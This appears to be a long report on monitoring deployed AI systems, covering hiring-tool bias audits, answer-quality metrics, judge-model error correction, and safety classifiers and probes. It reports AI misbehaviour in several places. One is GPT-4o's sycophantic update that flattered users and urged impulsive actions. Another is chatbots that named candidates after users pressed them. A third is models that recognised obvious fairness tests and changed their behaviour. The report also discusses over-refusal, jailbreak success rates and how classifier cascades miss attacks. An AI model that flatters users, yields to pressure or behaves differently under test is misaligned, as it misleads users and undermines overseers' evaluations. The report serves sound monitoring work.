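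Bommasani and colleagues had rare access to a hiring tool's decisions across many employers. Applicants played online games, and models from the vendor pymetrics then either recommended them or did not. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The pooled figures look acceptable. The tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and every other group also passed the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics pooled the data in the same way and found nothing to prompt scrutiny.

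But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did so for positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Of 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. After a correction for testing so many positions, 10.6% still did. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most favoured group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications.

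The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model before release, so the result supports checking for bias again once a model is in use. Such a gap warrants investigation but does not prove unlawful discrimination. The data are also several years old, and the tool was not a language model. Even grouping the positions by occupation hid nearly all of the gaps, and pooling can hide gaps in the same way for any operator with several products or branches.

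### Name swaps and other tests of language models

The bank's assistant writes free text, so it has no approval rate to compare. Testers can send it the same request under two different names and compare the answers. The method comes from labour economics. In a 2004 experiment, employers called back fictitious applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than those with distinctly Black names.

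In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers under different user names. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else. A second language model then judged whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor.

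Answers vary between runs anyway, so the researchers also counted the reverse cases and took the difference. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but in more than 2% when users asked the oldest model for a story. The judging model agreed well with human raters about gender but less well about race, so an operator that copies the method should have people check a sample of the ratings.

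Results from name swaps are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises one study in which models gave worse advice when prompts used names associated with racial minorities and women, and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female-sounding names. Names may affect newer models' answers less. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for repeated testing. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they measured.

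In that experiment, the models almost always recognised an obvious fairness test, in which identical applications appeared side by side under different names, and they ranked all the candidates equally. Such a test provides little evidence about ordinary use, so the researchers also mixed applications of varying quality to disguise the purpose. To check their method, they planted artificial disparities. It reliably detected the large ones but not the smallest, so it could have missed a small real bias.

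A name is also only one cue to a person's identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements of identity in 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. On average, answers to Black and white users differed little or not at all when the cue was a name, but often differed when it was dialect or an explicit statement. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue. If the bank tests only names, it could fail to notice that customers who write in a dialect get worse answers.

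Language models that judge people's work also need checks for bias. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) covers 18 models that scored call-centre staff from 3,000 real transcripts. Changing a detail about identity, context or style reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of yes-or-no judgments, depending on the model. More accurate models were not reliably fairer. To interpret these figures, an operator also needs to know how often judgments reverse when a model scores the same transcript again unchanged.

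### When the operator does not know who belongs to which group

All of these measures except name swaps need information about real customers, which operators often lack. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants and gender for 52%. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions as a result, because many positions had fewer than 30 applicants whose race was known. Some data are becoming scarcer. According to Littler's *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability*, a US rule of August 2026 ended the collection of disability information from federal contractors' applicants and employees.

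Some operators guess which group each person belongs to. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) tracks gender ratios over time in a recruiting tool, using both self-reported and inferred gender. Guessing tends to make gaps between groups look smaller. If the bank's two groups are the same size and it assigns a random 20% of each to the other, true approval rates of 60% and 45% appear as 57% and 48%. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold.

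The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, broadly the companies that develop AI for uses such as hiring. Amendments that came into force in summer 2026 widened the exception. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as covering both high-risk and other systems, for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

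Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the processing must be strictly necessary and that an operator must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would be enough. The operator must also replace names with codes, control access, limit onward sharing and delete the data in good time. The amendment creates no duty to look for bias. The bank would still have to ask its customers for the data, and many may decline to answer.

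### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the results are public. An independent auditor calculates selection rate ratios by race and gender, usually from historical data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

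Few employers published anything at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports nineteen audits in the first six months. Compliance is hard to measure because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and an employer that decides its tool is exempt has nothing to publish.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach, while the Comptroller's staff found 17. The city agreed to most of the recommended changes, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.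 By November 2026 WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was warning companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general.

This evidence shows whether employers and officials complied with the law, not whether hiring became fairer. Even full compliance might not reveal much about fairness. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers for an audit and does not address differences between positions. The pymetrics figures would have shown no problem if they had been pooled that way.

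### Performance, safety or compliance?

Bias can reasonably be classed under any of three domains, and the choice affects who looks for it and how they respond. If it is classed under performance, data scientists can break down the error rates they already produce by group, check them with every new version, and correct a faulty input quickly. However, they may still aim for the best overall figure, even when that makes results worse for one group. Suppose a new model reduces the error rate by one percentage point in a group of 9,000 people and raises it by five points in a group of 1,000. It makes 90 fewer errors in the first group and 50 more in the second, so overall accuracy improves.

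Treating bias as a safety matter puts the focus on the people it hurts. The bank would then set a limit for each group, read complaints alongside the statistics, and give somebody the power to pause the model. It would also check for problems that accuracy doesn't measure, such as a colder tone towards some customers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) makes bias a separate risk category for similar reasons. One of its examples is an assistant that gives fuller guidance to large academic hospitals than to small community ones.

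A compliance team might never look for that last problem, because the law does not usually protect small hospitals. The law largely determines which groups a compliance team compares, what it measures and when. This helps because a legal deadline is harder to postpone than an engineer's request, and the results go on record. But a yearly audit can miss a fault for months, and the law can change. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing discrimination cases that rest on unequal effects without proof of intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal employment regulator has moved to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. A bank that measured bias only to satisfy such rules might stop measuring it, even if its approval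 rates were as unequal as before.

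## Answer quality in language models, from 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and businesses soon began using language models to answer their customers' questions. The methods that banks used to monitor credit models did not carry over well. A bank could compare a credit model's predictions with later defaults, but a customer's question can have many acceptable answers, and usually no later event shows whether the customer received one.

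Automated word-by-word comparison with a reference answer is an unreliable measure of answer quality. It finds almost no overlap between "we charge £5 a day" and "the daily fee is five pounds", which mean the same thing, but only a one-word difference between "you will pay a fee" and "you will not pay a fee". Operators therefore combine several indirect signals.

### Agreement with the source documents

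The imaginary bank's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks passages from the bank's documents and the language model writes an answer from them. Groundedness is the extent to which those passages support the answer. A checking program can measure it by splitting the answer into claims and looking for support for each one in the passages. If an answer makes four claims about overdraft fees and the passages support three, the bank can record a score of 75% or count the whole answer as unsupported.

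The bank can check groundedness in live conversations without any ground truth. However, the check only measures whether an answer agrees with the documents, which may be wrong. When the assistant quoted the old fee schedule, its answers were fully grounded. A grounded answer can also leave out the one exemption that applies to the customer.

Naveed and colleagues note that operators need to measure retrieval separately from generation. Otherwise, operators can't tell whether a poor answer came from missing passages, irrelevant passages or a model that misused good ones.

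| Did the search find the right passage? | Is the answer grounded? | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | If the answer is still wrong, an outdated document or an omission |
| Yes | No | The language model, which ignored or misread the passage |
| No | Yes | The search, because the answer faithfully repeats the wrong passage |
| No | No | The search, then the model, which should have admitted that it had no answer |

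To measure retrieval, staff can take 500 real questions and mark the passage that answers each one. If the search returns that passage for 450 of them, its recall is 90%. They can also count how many of the returned passages are relevant, since irrelevant ones cost money and may lead the model to a wrong answer. In live traffic nobody has marked the right passage, so the bank needs a substitute, such as the share of questions for which the search finds no close match. That share would rise if customers started asking about a product missing from the documents, unless the search found closely matching passages about a different product.

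### Fixed test questions and human graders

The bank can also send the same test questions to the live system every hour or every day. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the results points to a change in the system rather than in what customers ask. The best test questions have one checkable answer, such as the current overdraft fee. They need to go through the same servers, settings and documents as customers' questions. But a fixed set omits whatever its writers did not think of, and somebody has to update the expected answers when the fees change.

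Small declines are hard to detect with a short list of questions. If the assistant normally passes 90% of 200 questions, chance can typically move the result by about two percentage points from one run to the next. The bank might need 1,800 questions in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%. It could use fewer if most questions gave the same result every time.

In human grading, staff draw a random sample of real customer conversations and score each answer against a written standard. This is usually the closest thing to ground truth, but it is slow, graders disagree, and a grader who does not know the fee rules may accept a fluent mistake. Samples are also small. If staff find 8 unsupported answers among 200, the estimated rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8%, so the rate could double without the next sample clearly showing it.

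### Judge models and their errors

A judge model is a language model that scores the outputs of another system. It receives the question, the retrieved passages, the answer and a description of what counts as a failure, and it returns a verdict. A judge can score all 100,000 conversations a day, which no team of people could do. But it makes mistakes, so the share of answers it flags can differ from the share that are bad.

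If the bank knows how often the judge errs, it can correct for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs the judge's recall and its specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Flags come partly from bad answers and partly from sound ones:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

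Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

If the judge flags 8% of answers as unsupported, with 80% recall and 95% specificity, the estimated share of answers that are actually unsupported is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. If each of the day's 100,000 conversations contains one answer, a 4% rate means 4,000 unsupported answers, of which the judge flags 3,200. It also flags 5% of the 96,000 sound answers, or 4,800, for a total of 8,000, which matches the 8% flagged.

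With this judge, the uncorrected figure overstates the true rate of unsupported answers when that rate is below 20% and understates it when the rate is above 20%. It also makes changes in the rate look smaller than they are.

The correction is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. With the same 8% of answers flagged:

| Specificity | Estimated share of unsupported answers |
|---|---|
| 92% | 0% |
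| 93% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 4.0% |
| 97% | 6.5% |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the formula's divisor, recall + specificity − 1, is small, the estimate becomes unstable and its confidence interval can widen sharply. When the divisor is zero, the judge flags good and bad answers equally often and provides no information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge does better than random guessing when it applies the formula.

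### How many answers people still have to label

People measure the judge's recall and specificity by labeling a set of answers that it has also scored. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. That would be precise enough to compare two mediocre systems, but the interval is far too wide for a figure as small as the bank's 4%.

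The judge may add little here. With labels for 100 sound and 100 unsupported answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either side of 4%. If staff instead graded 200 random answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be under 3 points. A margin of one point would require grading about 1,500 random answers, or labelling at least 3,000 sound answers to calibrate the judge. Nearly all of the judge's uncertainty comes from sound answers that it wrongly flags, so extra labels help most on sound answers. Lee and colleagues propose a pilot of about ten labels of each type, then a calculation of how to divide the rest.

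A judge is much better at tracking changes. As long as its recall and specificity stay the same, its calibration errors largely cancel out when the bank compares one day with another. On 100,000 answers, a rise in the flagged rate from 8% to 8.75% is far too large to be due to chance, and it corresponds to about one more unsupported answer per hundred.

The bank can also combine the two. One method in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* takes the failure rate people found in their sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between how often the judge flags answers in all traffic and in the sample. With the bank's judge, this would make 200 graded answers about as informative as 280. Lee and colleagues warn that such methods can become biased if the graded answers differ from the traffic, for example because staff graded last spring's conversations.

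Judges have scored fairly well in recent tests, but the samples were small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if two items from reviews of scientific papers were similar, using 164 pairs. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). With only 94 dissimilar pairs, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. If the bank's judge had the same record and flagged 8% of answers, the true share of unsupported answers could be anywhere from zero to about 8%.

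The study then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs and noted that this assumes constant error rates across all of them. That assumption can easily fail in a live system. A judge that performs well on short questions about fees may do badly on long conversations about debt, and if the supplier updates the judge, the flagged rate can jump while the assistant stays the same. The bank therefore has to measure its judge's error rates on its own conversations, and do so again after each change to either model. It can also have the judge rescore the same few hundred old answers every day, since a shift in those scores would show that the judge has changed.

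### User behaviour and OpenAI's sycophantic update

Users also provide evidence of answer quality when they click thumbs up or thumbs down, rephrase a question, ask for a human, abandon the conversation or complain. These signals are easy to collect and come from real use, so they can reveal faults that no tester anticipated. But a customer who does not know the overdraft fee may give a thumbs up to an answer that gets it wrong. Users may repeat a question because the answer was bad or because it prompted a new thought, and a fall in repeats may mean that people have given up. A complaint is stronger evidence, but most dissatisfied customers never complain, and those who do may wait weeks.

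Ratings can improve while the answers get worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

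Part of the problem was that OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update. This training gives each response a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI believes that using the ratings, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The A/B test was not an independent check because it also counted thumbs ratings, and a model trained to get good ratings is likely to get them in a test.

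Monitoring after release worked much faster. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early use, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday, staff could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

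OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, improving its A/B tests, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model first. Nearly all of this applies before full release. An operator such as the bank could also compare ratings with human grades every week. If ratings rise while graders find more bad advice, it should trust the graders.

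### Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025

A model's answers can also get worse without any change to the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude models degraded some answers for weeks in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Known reach | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
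| A wrong setting put stray text into answers, such as Thai characters in English | 25 August | Some answers from three models | 2 September |
| A software bug sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 25–26 August | Claude Haiku 3.5, possibly others | 4–12 September |

The routing fault had a small effect on average but a large one for some users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period.

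An average failure rate can hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose 10% of answers normally fail a quality test, but 30% fail when requests go to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only from 10% to 10.16%. If the operator breaks the results down by server group, it sees a failure rate of 30% in one group and 10% in the other.

The bug that discarded probable words was also hard to find because a workaround that engineers had installed for a related problem in December 2024 happened to hide it. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

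Anthropic monitored Claude with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and staff spot checks, and released new versions to small groups first. Users began complaining in early August, but the evaluations did not detect the decline in answer quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The complaints looked like normal variation at first, and they contradicted each other because some users had no trouble. When complaints spiked on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change that day in how traffic was spread across servers. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but slowed the diagnosis.

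Anthropic lacked a sensitive quality test on its production servers and a way to link complaints to recent changes. It said it would run quality evaluations continuously on production systems, develop tests that better distinguish working from broken versions, check for unexpected characters before release, and build tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the case as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

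### The same problem again in 2026

Users noticed another decline in March 2026, this time only in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three deliberate changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it tried to save computing costs by deleting old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug kept deleting reasoning at every later step until the company fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to write shorter replies, which it removed on 20 April.

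Internal tests did not reproduce the complaints at first. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a test that always starts a new session would miss it. Many staff also used a different build from the public one. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop in one of them. The bank would need well over a thousand test questions to detect a decline of about that size.

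The bug prevented the system from reusing stored text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. An operator that tracks cost per session may notice such a fault before any quality score changes.

Users supplied much of the evidence. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her findings, but the symptoms in the two accounts match closely. Her method uses the record of Claude's steps as well as the final answer. Such a record also matters when an operator judges whether an agent has completed its task.

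Anthropic now wants more staff to use the public build. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, remove lines one at a time to measure their effect, and introduce risky changes gradually. These measures are sensible, but the company had already promised better evaluations in September 2025, and users were still the first to report problems.

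### Outside tests of voting information

Outsiders can find errors without access to a company's logs. On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, the US broadcaster NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), which reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as questions, to resemble what voters type. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports the October results. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One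 in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In a separate comparison, 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit replied that it had compared its results with the web version's and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

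An earlier test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found that 12% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, close to the 13.9% in the later study. Its total fault rate was 29%, about twice the later figure, because it also counted incomplete or unclear answers, which made up more than half of the faulty ones. An operator needs to check what each error rate counts before comparing them.

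NPR also ran its own small test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts, in which the reporters often said the user was in a hurry. A test that stopped at the first reply would have recorded five correct refusals.

Anthropic had tested Claude on election questions in April, but it measured how often the models searched the web, not how accurate their answers were. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two models ran a web search for 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and concludes that users consistently reach current information. However, a search can return last year's deadline, and the model can misread a correct page. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the date in each answer with the state's official one. The October study may also have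 covered different versions of Claude, so its results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

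## Harmful outputs and misuse, from 2022

An answer can be accurate, well grounded and quick and still harm someone. If the bank's assistant writes a fraudster a flawless letter from a fake debt collector, the letter will score well on every measure of answer quality. Safety monitoring therefore needs its own definitions of failure.

### What safety monitoring counts

Prohibited content is the simplest case. The operator writes a policy, for example against helping with scams, and counts the answers that break it.

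Dangerous advice is harder to count when it answers an innocent request. For example, a customer with three loans might ask how to get through the month, and the assistant might suggest a fourth. A filter for prohibited content would let this answer through because the request is proper and no forbidden words appear, so only a reader who understands debt would object.

An accurate answer can still be inappropriate when a user is in crisis. For example, if a customer writes that they owe £20,000 and see no way out, explaining repayment plans is not enough.

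Some harm builds up over many conversations. A lonely bank customer might ask for reassurance about money every night and gradually stop discussing it with their family, even though each answer is kind and sensible. The bank would have to follow that customer over several weeks to notice this.

Misuse by account holders may be visible only across a group of accounts. One request for a polite payment reminder is ordinary, but 400 of them from 30 new accounts, each naming a different lender, probably mean fraud. Rao and colleagues put misuse under security, and the bank could do the same as long as one team is responsible for it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A bank that has never thought of payment reminders as a risk is unlikely to have a detector for them.

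### Harm delivered, refusals and over-refusal

The rate of harm delivered is the share of conversations in which a harmful answer reaches the user. The refusal rate is the share of all requests that the system declines, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines. An operator needs all three because any one of them can improve while the system gets worse.

The table compares three versions of the assistant on a day when 100 of the 100,000 conversations contain a harmful request.

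| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Harm delivered | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 240 | 0.04% | 0.3% | 0.24% |
| B | 10 | 210 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.21% |
| C | 5 | 2,905 | 0.005% | 3% | 2.9% |

Versions A and B have the same refusal rate, but A delivers four times as much harmful output. Version C delivers the least, but it refuses nearly 3,000 innocent customers a day. Some of them may be asking about scams because they have just lost money to one, so refusing them can also do harm.

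How much harm an assistant does also depends on what people ask for. If a fraud ring moves to another bank and harmful requests halve, the harm will halve too, even though the assistant hasn't improved.

Over-refusal takes much less work to measure than harmful answers that got through. Staff can easily find refusals in the logs, read a few hundred and count the mistaken ones, but the harmful answers are as hard to find as any other case a detector has missed.

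Some responses fall between an answer and a refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which *Helping people when they need it most* describes as sometimes giving a partial or high-level answer instead of unsafe detail. Operators of such a model need a third label for partial answers, or the measured refusal rate will fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

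The first layer of detection is usually a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. An input classifier reads the request and can block it before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it before it is finished.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen both the prompts a model receives and the responses it produces. Staff write a "constitution" listing what is and isn't allowed, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that reviews how large companies screen traffic, summarises the first results. In a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, blocking about 95% of the attacks that would have worked without them.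 Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the cost from the average length of 1,000 real exchanges.

This design can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and answer together. Testers found serious gaps about half as often per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

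### Cheap screening first

To save compute, operators screen all traffic with a lightweight classifier and run a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flags. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In Anthropic's first version of this cascade, a weaker classifier screened every exchange with about a third of the compute the strong classifier needed, and the strong classifier then checked about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the strong classifier on everything, and the weaker classifier accounted for 77% of that compute.

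The next step was to cut the computation needed for the first stage to almost nothing by using a probe, a small formula applied to the numbers a language model already computes internally while it writes. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 20,000 times fewer calculations per token than a small separate classifier. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not raise an alarm. A bank that rents its model from a supplier usually has no access to the model's internal numbers, so it would depend on the supplier to run a probe.

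| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious gaps found per 1,000 test attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then strong one | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then strong classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

*Exstill* gives convincing evidence of a large saving: Anthropic's newer screening uses roughly 1% of computing, down from 23.7%. The last row comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, in which the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges.

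The evidence that the last design is also the safest is weaker. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found only one "serious gap", meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. If the design were only as safe as the one in the row above, testers would still have found one or none about half the time.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the fall did not come from the new architecture. *Exstill* describes the 0.05% as the share of harmless queries refused, but it is the share of all queries, including any that deserved refusal. These classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a bank should not expect such low rates when screening for bad advice about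 debt.

### False alarms depend on the traffic

Google DeepMind has published some of the most detailed error rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to classify each request, at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests can closely resemble questions from people defending against such attacks.

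| Type of traffic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests wrongly flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Very long coding requests | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Short questions about security | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Conversations about security over several turns | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long requests | 6.1% | 3.0% |
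| Conversations that turn malicious over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Requests that another model had disguised | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The probe's recall ranges from about 98% on known jailbreaks to 57% on disguised requests. The false positive rate varies even more. If 2% of a service's traffic consists of innocent security questions and the rest is ordinary, those questions cause about half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's false alarms. An operator that adopts a published false positive rate needs to know what traffic it was measured on.

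Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with the language model. The probe decides the clear cases alone and passes the uncertain ones, fewer than a tenth of all cases, to the language model. The combination had a slightly lower error than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. The result also reflects the researchers' choice to weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Google has deployed probes of this kind, but they do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

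A cascade also lowers recall, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the bank's first classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations and the second catches 90% of those it receives, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. False alarms fall much more sharply. If the first stage wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations and the second wrongly flags 2% of those passed on, about 100 false alarms a day remain, alongside 86 real ones. Nearly half of the alerts are therefore real, compared with 8% for the single detector in the base-rate example.

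According to *Exstill*, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which small, fast classifiers select what a slower reasoning model examines. The slower model sometimes runs in parallel with the conversation to avoid delay. It may then finish after the user has read the answer, too late to prevent the harm but still useful for decisions about the account.

### Human review and user reports

With two stages, the bank's staff would have about 186 flagged conversations a day to read. At three minutes each, that takes a little over nine hours, compared with 54 hours with the single detector. People can consider context that a classifier lacks, and their verdicts provide the labels used to measure the classifiers. They should also read some unflagged conversations, because otherwise nobody will discover a type of harm that the first stage always misses.

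Experts do not always agree about what counts as harmful. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 answers about serious mental-health situations, they agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71 to 77% of the time. If each expert errs independently and equally often, 75% agreement would mean that each is wrong about 15% of the time. An operator couldn't then show that its detector is 95% accurate by comparing it with one expert's verdicts.

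User reports may reveal cases like the fourth loan, but a fraudster who gets a good scam letter has no reason to complain, and the person who receives it may not be a customer. The bank therefore needs a reporting channel open to outsiders and should treat a lack of reports as only weak evidence of safety.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures on how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, describing its method in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Staff wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond, had outside clinicians review the guides, and used them to estimate how common these conversations are in real traffic.

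| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in poor responses in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

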